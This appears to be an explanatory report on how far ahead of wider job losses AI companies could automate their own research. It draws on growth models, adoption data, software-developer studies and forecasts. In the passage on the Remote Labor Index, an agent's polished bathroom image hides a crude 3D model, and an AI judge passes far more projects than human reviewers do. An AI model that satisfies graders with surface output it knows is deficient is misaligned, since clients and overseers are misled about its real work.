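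The same author thinks models have a shorter horizon on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. If a model's horizon on METR's tasks were 10 hours, it would be about 200 hours on easily verified tasks and less than 10 hours on a typical internal task. Automatic checking therefore helps with part of AI research, but much of a researcher's ordinary work may be nearly as hard to automate as other office work.

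### Narrow and broad capabilities

If AI masters AI research first, its other skills might then improve just as fast or lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues work out when each would happen by distinguishing the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce value elsewhere.

The link to the wider economy is the passthrough, the percentage rise in broad capabilities when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. As before, algorithmic progress accelerates by itself if the loop strength, *d* + (*p* × *e* × *c*), is above 1, but *c* and *e* now refer only to narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the condition is

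loop strength + change in passthrough > 1,

where the change in passthrough is the percentage by which the passthrough itself rises or falls when efficiency goes up by 1 per cent.

In an example with invented values, the loop strength is 1.1 and the change in passthrough is −0.3. Algorithmic progress accelerates because the loop strength is above 1, but broad capabilities don't accelerate because the sum of the two values is 0.8, which is below 1. The table starts with efficiency growing by 10 per cent a month and a passthrough of 0.5.

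| Algorithmic efficiency | Monthly growth in efficiency | Passthrough | Monthly growth in broad capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | 10% | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 0.25 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 15.8% | 0.13 | 2.0% |

The first tenfold rise in efficiency takes about 21 months and the second about 16. Broad capabilities keep improving, but more and more slowly. If the passthrough kept falling at this rate, broad capabilities would never exceed 5.3 times their starting level, however efficient the algorithms became. If the change in passthrough were only −0.05, the sum would be 1.05, and both efficiency and broad capabilities would accelerate.

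Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the passthrough could fall if existing training methods are enough for AI to beat people at improving algorithms, but a lack of data holds it back in other practical work. Nobody has measured the passthrough. The closest evidence is that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen along a nearly straight line as computing power has multiplied, so there is no sign that better training is having less effect on capabilities overall. But benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to score, so scores could keep rising steadily while progress in messier work slows down.

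The model is about economic output and doesn't include employment. In the example, broad capabilities more than double during the first tenfold rise in efficiency. Even though progress is slowing, that might be enough to make AI cheaper than people in many jobs. Output could also accelerate without much displacement if cheaper services attracted enough new customers.

Even a narrow acceleration would affect some jobs directly, because better coding agents are also useful outside AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs, or about 1 per cent of all employment. Losing all of them would be a disaster for programmers but would not amount to broad job loss.

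### Whether research skills would spread to other work

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives reasons to expect a low passthrough. He thinks AI research may be automated soon, but he doesn't expect AI that is good at everything to follow soon after. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Reed begins by observing that models get good at what they practise. The internet contains millions of actual programs, but only descriptions of most other work and advice about it. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write convincing strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

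Reed argues that even if automated researchers invented algorithms that learned from data a thousand times more efficiently, the algorithms wouldn't help with many tasks, because the relevant data don't exist in any usable form. He doesn't think simulations would solve this either, because AI researchers confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether their simulated company behaved like a real one. Some facts, such as how customers will react to a new product, don't exist until someone tries to sell it.

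Reed concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their models throughout the economy, or rebuild parts of it themselves, to give the models the practice they need. He makes an exception for coding, and for some legal, marketing and communications work that models can practise inside the AI companies.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* illustrates the problem with judging progress from inside a data centre. The Center and Scale Labs run the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. People decide whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. The Center also built an AI judge and tuned it to match the human verdicts on older models. On two newer models, the judge passed 18 and 19 per cent of projects, while people passed 6 and 8 per cent.

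In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An AI judge would have to open the 3D file to notice, and AI is still bad at using that kind of software. A company that trained models to satisfy such a judge could record large gains that no client would see. Still, the judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it would have been of some use as a guide.

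Cunningham and colleagues describe how narrow progress could still spread to other jobs. A system built to do well on benchmarks might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples and keeps learning while in use. The algorithm wouldn't need records of every job in advance, just as a new employee usually starts out knowing nothing about the firm's customers and becomes useful within months. Reed doubts that automated researchers could develop such an algorithm in isolation, because they would need a wide range of real problems to tell a good one from a bad one.

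The disagreement is therefore about whether coding, mathematics, games and other problems available in a data centre are varied enough to produce a general ability to learn. Recent results slightly support the idea that they are. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a model works out unfamiliar environments, and OpenAI reports a score of 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI changed two settings for the run, which may explain much of the difference. These environments also have definite goals, unlike most of the work Reed has in mind.

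If Reed is right, AI research could be largely automated well before most other work. Reed agrees with Erdil and Barnett that AI will have to spread through the economy before it can transform it, but he doesn't think it has to spread before it can automate AI research. Even if he is right, putting models to work in thousands of firms to collect data could displace people in other jobs in the meantime.

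### Results on research, office work and computer use

Current models' results should give some idea of whether research skills are improving faster than other skills. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, include results on two demanding tests of ordinary computer work. One is OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 desktop computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Most involve moving information between applications, and *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that agents take an average of more than 250 steps per task, up from fewer than 30 in the first version. The other is Agents' Last Exam. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), it has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, which agents must do in real software.

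| Test | Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at the command line | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Desktop computer use | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks from many professions | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

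Scores are much higher in mathematics, but those for coding and other computer work overlap. The scores don't mean much by themselves because they depend on how hard the designers made each test. The gains are a little more informative. The two largest were 23 percentage points on AutomationBench and 21 on Terminal-Bench, so progress between these two models wasn't limited to the skills that AI research needs.

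The OSWorld 2.0 score also gives partial credit. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which reports results on the same benchmark, distinguishes this from a binary score that counts only tasks completed perfectly. An agent that fills in nine of ten fields correctly on an expense claim might get 90 per cent under partial credit and zero under the binary score. Astra's average of 72.6 per cent could therefore mean that it completed nearly three-quarters of the tasks perfectly, or none of them. An employer would have to find and fix the mistakes in any task completed imperfectly.

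The Remote Labor Index is stricter, and its scores are much lower. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 produced work as good as or better than the professional's on 15.8 per cent of projects, although The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent. Less than eight months earlier, the best agent had scored 2.5 per cent. Part of the rise comes from better software around the models, including a separate agent that criticises the work before submission.

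Even so, the agent isn't obviously cheaper than a freelancer. The 240 projects were worth an average of $600 each, and the Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every project reached that limit, each acceptable result would cost about $950, and someone would still have to pick out the acceptable ones. The projects also include a lot of design, video and architecture, so they aren't typical of office work.

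Time horizons are one way to compare different kinds of work. In February 2026, Epoch AI reported that METR's time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for METR's main tasks, which are largely software work. Both horizons were doubling about twice a year. At that rate, computer use would take roughly three years to reach the level the main tasks were already at. Faster growth would shorten the lag, and computer use may have caught up somewhat since then.

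This calculation assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but on the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. AI can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet it fails to transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A three-year lag is therefore a rough guide to particular kinds of computer use and shouldn't be applied to office work in general.

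One of Epoch AI's writers had a similar experience when he tried to hand over three parts of his own job that February. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but its results were badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a readable article with so many small errors that he would rather have started again. The dullest task, moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, went worst. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text, and a ChatGPT agent invented the footnotes. He gave AI an even chance of managing the economic model by late 2027, but not until mid-2028 for moving the article. Newer models did much better on the institute's tasks in October, so these examples may be out of date.

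Performance is just as uneven within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite results published by Anthropic and OpenAI in which models generally did better than people at optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours. The same models rarely solved complex debugging problems. Both kinds of problem involve code and are core parts of AI research. How easily an agent can check its progress seems to predict its performance better than whether the job belongs to a researcher or an office worker.

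## Estimating the delay between capable AI and job losses

Even when an AI system can do every task in a job, employers have to adopt it, reorganise the work around it, find a way to check its output and decide who is responsible for its mistakes before it can replace workers. They may also keep their staff if cheaper work brings in enough new customers. AI companies can skip most of these steps when they use a new model in their own research, so they could automate that research years before other employers automate their work.

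### From a capable model to a lost job

Suppose an insurer has 100 people who settle household claims, and a new model can do all their work for a tenth of the cost. The insurer tests the model on old claims, signs a contract and connects the model to its payment system and customer records. It then has to change its procedures, because its rules on who may approve a payment were written for a process in which a person reads the file.

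Checking the model's work can use up much of the saving. If staff reread every claim, and rereading takes half as long as settling a claim did, the insurer still needs 50 of its 100 people. It would need fewer if it checked only a sample, but first it needs enough experience with the model to know how often the model makes expensive mistakes. Legal responsibility can also keep people in the process. If the model wrongly refuses to pay for a burnt-down house, the customer will sue the insurer, and a regulator may insist that a named employee approve every refusal.

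Whether jobs are then lost depends on demand. Cheaper claims handling doesn't increase the number of claims, so an insurer whose staff can settle twice as many claims needs half as many staff. A translation agency might attract new customers by lowering its prices. If each translator produces twice as much and orders double, the agency needs as many translators as before. If orders rise by only 50 per cent, it needs 75 of every 100 translators.

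An AI company faces few of these obstacles in its own research. Its researchers can use a new model as soon as it works, before any customer has it, and their agents already have access to the company's code and chips. Experiments need no outside approval, and a failed one harms no customer. The company also has a use for every improvement it can find, so demand doesn't limit the work. Checking is the main exception, since human code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

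### How fast firms adopt AI

According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, with both figures based on the same Census Bureau question. At that rate, half a percentage point a month, the share would reach 50 per cent after another 56 months.

But new technologies tend to spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, fastest when about half of the potential users have them, and then slowly again. The usual formula is the logistic curve, on which ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] rises by the same amount every month, where *p* is the share of firms using the technology. This quantity rises from −1.52 at 18 per cent to −1.27 at 22 per cent, or about 0.031 a month. At that rate, *p* would reach 50 per cent, where the quantity is zero, in about 40 months, around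 the end of 2029.

| Share of US firms using AI | Time after reaching 22% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 months |
| 80% | 85 months (7 years) |
| 90% | 110 months (9 years) |

The 40-month estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two data points. Rounding in the two shares alone could move it to anywhere between 32 and 55 months. The curve also assumes that every firm eventually adopts AI. If 30 per cent never do, it will take 48 months for half of all firms to be using it.

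The share of firms using AI also understates the share of workers it could affect, because large firms adopt AI sooner. *Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that 4.6 per cent of US firms used AI in 2021, but those firms employed 21.7 per cent of workers. It puts AI use in 2026 at about 50 per cent. If that figure also refers to workers, about half of them may already work at firms that use AI.

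Working at a firm that uses AI is very different from losing a job to it. A firm can count as a user even if only a few of its staff use AI, and many firms that adopt it to save labour don't cut jobs. In a government survey covering 2020 to 2022, 37 per cent of firms using AI said they wanted to automate tasks their workers did. Only 6 per cent said AI had reduced their workforce, while 11 per cent said it had increased it and 83 per cent reported no change. These answers date from before firms could use AI agents, so they are weak evidence about the effects of current models.

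More recent figures also suggest that firms adopt AI before they save much money with it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. If the new users had replaced many of their staff with cheaper software, that share would probably have risen. However, it doesn't measure the size of the effects, so firms that already reported one could now be saving much more.

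### Weak links and the speed of growth

A task that AI can't do, which economists call a weak link, may limit how much AI can raise a worker's output. A tax adviser might spend 36 hours a week on work that AI can do and 4 hours in meetings with clients who insist on seeing a person. If AI does the 36 hours of work instantly, she can spend all 40 hours in meetings and serve ten times as many clients, but no more than that, however good the AI gets. If a twentieth of the work must stay human instead of a tenth, output per worker can rise at most twentyfold.

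This limit on output doesn't protect jobs. If AI let each tax adviser serve ten times as many clients, a firm with ten advisers and a fixed number of clients would need only one. All ten would keep their jobs only if the firm found ten times as many clients.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, while the output of all other tasks stays the same. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, GDP is multiplied by

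[1/(1 − *s*)]^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP. Wages account for about two-thirds, so automating the work that earns half of all wages would affect about a third of GDP.

| Elasticity of substitution | GDP gain from infinitely productive software | GDP gain from automating half of all labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | 0.9% | 19% |
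| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti give 18 per cent instead of 19 because of rounding. The choice of elasticity changes the result much more. In a January 2026 version of the paper, they used an elasticity of 0.5 and got a gain of 50 per cent. By March they had lowered the elasticity to 0.3.

The formula also keeps the output of every other task constant, which means that the people who did the automated work find no other work. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, the number of workers on those tasks would double. With an elasticity of 0.3, GDP would then rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19. The 19 per cent gain therefore doesn't imply that few people would lose their jobs, since it is calculated as if workers who earn half of all wages had lost theirs and found no others.

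The full model lets automation spread over time and assumes that everyone who loses a task moves to another. It starts from past automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people did 67 per cent of the tasks in the US private business sector in 1950 and 19 per cent in 2023. The human share fell by about 1.7 per cent a year, but people found other work.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have in the business sector as a whole. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, where their advantage is 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes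 infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

The dates in the fast simulation are misleading because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the actual trend. The simulation is more useful for estimating how long automation would take. Even if every industry began to automate as quickly as the computer industry, removing the weak links would take about 40 years.

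### How much the growth model shows about jobs

The estimates of past automation are the least reliable part of the model. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and judge what share of each was automatic in different years. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in the business sector falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The historical data end in 2023, so they contain almost nothing about language models.

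Firms in the model switch from people to machines as soon as machines are cheaper, so contracts, retraining and regulation don't cause the slow growth. Adding them would slow it further. But the model can't forecast unemployment, because every worker in it has a job by assumption. It therefore supports a long delay before AI transforms the economy, but not a long delay before people lose their jobs.

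Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that the elasticity stops mattering once people no longer do the tasks that limit output. The blogger expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth explodes once machines can do every task. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also writes that a large acceleration requires automating the vast majority of weak links. The main disagreement is about dates, and the blogger's dates depend on rapid progress in robotics. That progress would matter much less to an AI company, because its research requires little manual work.

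### A model with unemployment

Chequer and colleagues' model allows for unemployment. In it, AI learns a job from data that workers generate by doing it. Once a firm has enough data, it can either keep the worker and give AI part of the job, or dismiss the worker and use AI alone. People who lose their jobs can retrain in skills that AI doesn't have.

A firm that keeps the worker produces

(*h*^ρ + *d*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

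before costs, where *h* is the worker's remaining skill, *d* is the AI's data and ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. If ρ were 1, the two would simply add up, and a worker and an AI that could each produce one unit alone would produce two together. The team's estimate of ρ is 0.484, which means that together they produce about 4.2 units. Dismissing the worker would give up most of that.

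The team estimated ρ from the wages of workers at firms that adopted AI in 2021 and 2022. Wages of the most exposed workers grew 2 to 3 per cent more than those of their colleagues, which is consistent with AI making these workers more valuable. The average includes some losses, because exposed workers did much worse at firms where AI had reduced the workforce.

The team then simulated extreme improvements in AI by 2042. The table gives the unemployment rate the model eventually settles at and the rate at which people retrain.

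| Change by 2042 | Long-run unemployment | Retraining rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 17% |
| Adopting AI costs 90% less | 4.4% | 4% |
| AI can do nine times as large a share of new workers' skills | 6.3% | 69% |
| Both of these | 5.0% | 57% |
| AI's data go out of date 90% more slowly | 6.2% | 34% |
| AI and workers become perfect substitutes | 5.6% | 33% |
| Perfect substitutes, and nine times the share of skills | 14.8% | 62% |

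Unemployment stays below 6.5 per cent in every case but the last. With the US labour force of November 2026, a rate of 6.3 per cent instead of 4.5 means about 3 million more unemployed people, and a rate of 14.8 per cent means nearly 18 million more. These are long-run rates, so unemployment could be higher while people retrain.

The result depends heavily on retraining. If the share of new workers' skills that AI can do grows ninefold, to 75 per cent, the retraining rate has to quadruple to keep unemployment at 6.3 per cent. People can retrain successfully in the model because AI never learns the other 25 per cent. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that AI becomes good at everything an employer would pay for.

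The estimate of ρ is also old, since it describes firms that adopted AI before or just after ChatGPT's release. The team acknowledges that the survey may not capture the effects of modern language models. A worker who gained from a prediction tool in 2022 might not gain from an agent that can do the whole job. This matters because, in the team's results, changing ρ and the share of skills together more than triples unemployment.

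The assumption that AI must learn from workers' data is more plausible, and resembles Reed's argument that AI companies will have to deploy their models in the economy to give them practice. The assumption could be wrong if automated research produced AI that learned from a few examples, which would shorten the delay outside AI research.

The two models treat complementarity between AI and people differently. Chequer and colleagues' ρ of 0.484 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 1.9, while Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. Both could be right, because Jones and Tonetti's elasticity is between tasks across the economy, while the other is between a worker and an AI in one job. Human tasks put a ceiling on output only when the elasticity is below 1. In Chequer and colleagues' model, AI could produce without workers, but unemployment is low because workers add a lot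 to what AI produces.

### Software development as a test case

Software developers adopted coding agents early, use the same ones as AI researchers, and leave detailed records of their work. Their experience is therefore the best available evidence of what happens after a firm outside the AI industry gets capable tools.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a change to a program that a developer submits for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The conditions were unusually good, with no limit on spending on AI tools and strong encouragement from management.

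Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started to use AI and kept rising with practice, while the announcement had little effect. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The monthly bill for Claude Code had risen from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

Not all of the increase was due to AI. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46 per cent. Two stricter methods gave increases of 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though the team thinks these methods miss gains that build up with use. It treats its results as an upper bound for the industry because few companies have such favourable conditions. AI raised output by 44 per cent in projects started since 2022 and by 12 per cent in older ones,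 where the gain was not statistically significant. Most banks and insurers depend on old software, so they may have to wait longer for large gains.

Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests each reviewer handled doubled, while the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with written review comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of their changes, so quality didn't suddenly collapse, but that measure would miss defects that cause trouble only later.

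More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

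| Stage of the work | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

The number of commits rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work in later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, close to the 0.3 in Jones and Tonetti's model. The study mostly covers public projects, so its results may not apply to software that companies write for their own use.

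Customers are another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but people didn't spend more time with new apps overall, at least judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) found an even wider gap between use and output with earlier tools. AI wrote an estimated 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but raised the amount of code that developers contributed by only 3.6 per cent.

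A firm would need 36 of every 100 developers to produce as many commits as before, but 77 to produce as many releases. If every US employer cut its developers by 23 per cent, based on the release figure, about 390,000 of the country's 1.7 million software engineering jobs would go. If none of those developers found other work, the unemployment rate would rise by about 0.2 percentage points.

The company in He and colleagues' study seems to have done the opposite. Its pull requests rose 3.1-fold in total and 2.09-fold per active developer, so about one and a half times as many people must have been writing code. Some may have been managers who had returned to programming, and a growing company is not typical. Still, doubling output per developer didn't lead this company to use fewer developers. That fits the payroll study, in which only young workers fared worse.

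AI companies face the same problem with review as ordinary software firms, but they don't need to wait for customers, so their automated research could benefit more from the same coding tools.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the delay. The software company needed ten months to double its output per developer, under very good conditions. If half of US firms are using AI in 40 months and then need another ten to reorganise, they will reach the same point in just over four years. Job losses could come later, or never, if demand grows as it seems to have at the software company.

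### Why the delay could be short

The four-year estimate assumes that people do the work of introducing AI. Capable agents could do much of this work, such as connecting old databases, writing new procedures and training staff. Among firms that had tested AI between 2016 and 2018, 11 per cent said in the government survey that a lack of skilled people had held them back, and 8 per cent blamed unreliable data. Weighted by employment, both figures were 36 per cent, so these problems mainly affected large firms. A good enough agent could help solve both. If such help doubled the speed of adoption on the logistic curve, half of US firms would be using AI in 20 months instead of 40.

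Automated AI research would strengthen this argument, because systems that can do research could also help every customer install them. But agents can't take on an insurer's legal responsibility, and an insurer has good reason not to let a new system rewrite its payment rules unsupervised.

Firms may also give up human checks sooner than expected. At the software company, automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement, because reviewers couldn't keep up. A competitor that checks less can charge less, which pushes other firms to cut their checks too. Firms are most likely to do this where mistakes do little damage and are easy to reverse, as is often the case in software.

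New firms could avoid the slow work of reorganising. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 people, and a newcomer built around AI takes a fifth of the customers with a tenth of the usual staff per customer. The old firms now need 800 people and the newcomer 20, so 180 jobs have gone even though none of the old firms has adopted AI. A survey of adoption would show only one more firm using AI. The larger gains in newer code at the company in He and colleagues' study support the idea that starting afresh is easier. But customers have to switch, and the marketplace data suggest that they don't quickly take up new software just because there is more of it. In industries such as banking and medicine, newcomers also need licences.

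Job losses could also come all at once in a recession. A profitable firm with 100 employees might keep them all even if AI lets it do the same work with 70, because dismissals are unpopular and managers have more urgent things to do. If its orders then fall by 10 per cent, it has a reason to reorganise and cuts its staff to the 63 it needs. When orders recover, it hires seven people back and leaves the other 30 jobs unfilled. In this case the delay ends when the economy turns down rather than when adoption passes some threshold, and the job losses are hard to predict from employment figures.

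The United States had no recession between the release of ChatGPT and late 2026, so almost all the evidence on how firms use AI comes from years when they had little pressure to cut staff. A recession might also slow adoption, because firms short of money put off new projects. That would matter less for AI tools that cost a few hundred dollars a month per employee than for robots or factories, which firms must pay for upfront.

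## Forecasting how long research automation and job losses could stay apart

If employers need about four years to adopt AI and reorganise around it, AI companies could automate their own research well before most other work changes. That gap would be shorter if automated research quickly produced AI that could do most other jobs, or if AI companies could pay for their research only by selling systems that replace workers. Several forecasters expect AI to take over AI research by about 2028. Forecasts of job losses vary far more, and hardly anyone has forecast both together.

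### How faster research could reach other jobs

Once AI does all AI research, the pace of progress depends heavily on the return to research, or how much more efficient algorithms become when research effort grows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the AI workforce would then grow in step with efficiency. On that assumption, progress would speed up if the return were above 1 and slow down if it were below. The paper uses estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Its contributors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

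The average of those estimates implies that each doubling of efficiency takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as it is today.

Faster progress would shorten the time that other skills lag behind research skills. Suppose that when AI takes over AI research, its ability to use office software lags by eight doublings of efficiency, or three years at today's pace. At the accelerating pace, those eight doublings would take less than 17 months. Employers would still have to adopt the better AI, so job losses would come later than that.

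The acceleration itself is uncertain, because the 90 per cent range for two of the three research areas includes returns below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. The calculation leaves out shortages of chips and data.

Other skills might also improve more slowly than research skills. In biology, for example, AI may have to wait for slow, expensive experiments. Chan, Winter and colleagues accept that AI could become superhuman at mathematics and computer security long before it is superhuman at everything.

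### The economic feedback loop

AI companies also have to pay for the chips that run their research. Some of the money could come from AI's effect on the rest of the economy, which *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models as an economic feedback loop. When AI does some of the tasks that workers used to do, the economy produces more. Part of the extra output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers, and output rises again. In a technological loop that operates alongside this one, AI workers help improve algorithms and chips, so the same money buys more AI labour.

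Growth becomes explosive, meaning that it keeps getting faster, if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. A simplified version of the condition is

*E* + *T* > 1.

When AI labour rises by 1 per cent, it rises by a further *E* per cent because extra output is spent on chips, and by a further *T* per cent because chips and algorithms improve. Suppose *E* is 0.2 and *T* is 0.9. The total is 1.1, so each round of growth is larger than the last. Without *E*, the total is only 0.9 and the rounds shrink. In this invented example, AI companies could not keep accelerating unless AI also raised output elsewhere.

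The loop may need little automation, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. In their model, growth becomes explosive once AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector. Automating a task in computing hardware research counts about ten times as much as automating one in the production of ordinary goods and services. In a simulation with fully automated software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

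If 5 per cent of tasks meant 5 per cent of US jobs, and nobody who lost one found another, about 8 million people would be out of work. Job losses would be as high as in a severe recession, but most people would still be working when growth took off. The economic loop therefore doesn't require AI to displace most workers first. But it makes the gap harder to sustain, because an economy growing that fast would soon change most people's work.

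These thresholds are probably too low. The model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so, unlike in Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks that only people can do never cap output. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks matter, and find that growth can still become explosive if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Growth that is only just explosive could also take many decades to become dramatic. Cunningham and colleagues include an economic loop in their own model but leave estimating its strength to future work.

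### Who pays for the chips

An AI company can buy more chips before the whole economy grows. Investors can pay for them in the hope of later profits, and so can the company's own revenue, which can be enormous for one firm while still being a tiny share of the national economy.

A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue (a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in September. About 164 million people had jobs in the United States in November. If they earn an average of $75,000 a year, US wages total about $12.3 trillion, and the two companies' combined annualised revenue equals 1.1 per cent of that.

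Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, more than five times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The four companies can draw on earnings from advertising, shopping and cloud computing, so an AI company with backers like these could automate its research before its products had replaced many workers.

This can't go on indefinitely. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. If the two companies' revenue had to triple every year to pay for such growth, it would equal 3 per cent of US wages after one year, 10 per cent after two and 30 per cent after three, in late 2029. Revenue on that scale would be hard to earn without changing much of paid work. If AI takes over AI research in 2028, investors might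 have to cover the shortfall for only a couple of years.

Revenue is a poor measure of how many workers AI has replaced, though. If customers paid a tenth of the wages they saved, $135 billion of revenue would correspond to $1.35 trillion of wages, or 11 per cent of the US total. If they bought AI to help staff they kept, they would have saved no wages. Many customers are also outside the United States or don't use AI for work.

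### Forecasts of research automation

Clark estimated a more than 60 per cent chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He argues that AI can already do much of the engineering, but he is less sure that it can come up with original ideas. In a test of fine-tuning small models, the best AI systems improved the models about half as much as the human researchers who had prepared the official versions.

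Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he gave the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research. Members of his team disagree about timing. Hamamoto (2026) reports in *What Is AI 2040?* that the project's newer scenario, *AI 2040*, uses 2030 as its default date because the lead author, Thomas Larsen, thought that year about as likely as not when he started work on it.

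| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What would happen | When | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement | Over 60% likely by the end of 2028 | Current trends continue |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | AI research is fully automated | Even odds by the end of 2028 | None stated |
| Larsen | Before July 2026 | AI research is fully automated | About even odds by 2030 | Governments don't intervene |
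| Chan, Winter and colleagues | September 2026 | AI can do research projects that take a person months | Mid-2028 | Time horizons keep doubling about every three months |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | OpenAI has an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A company target, with no probability attached |

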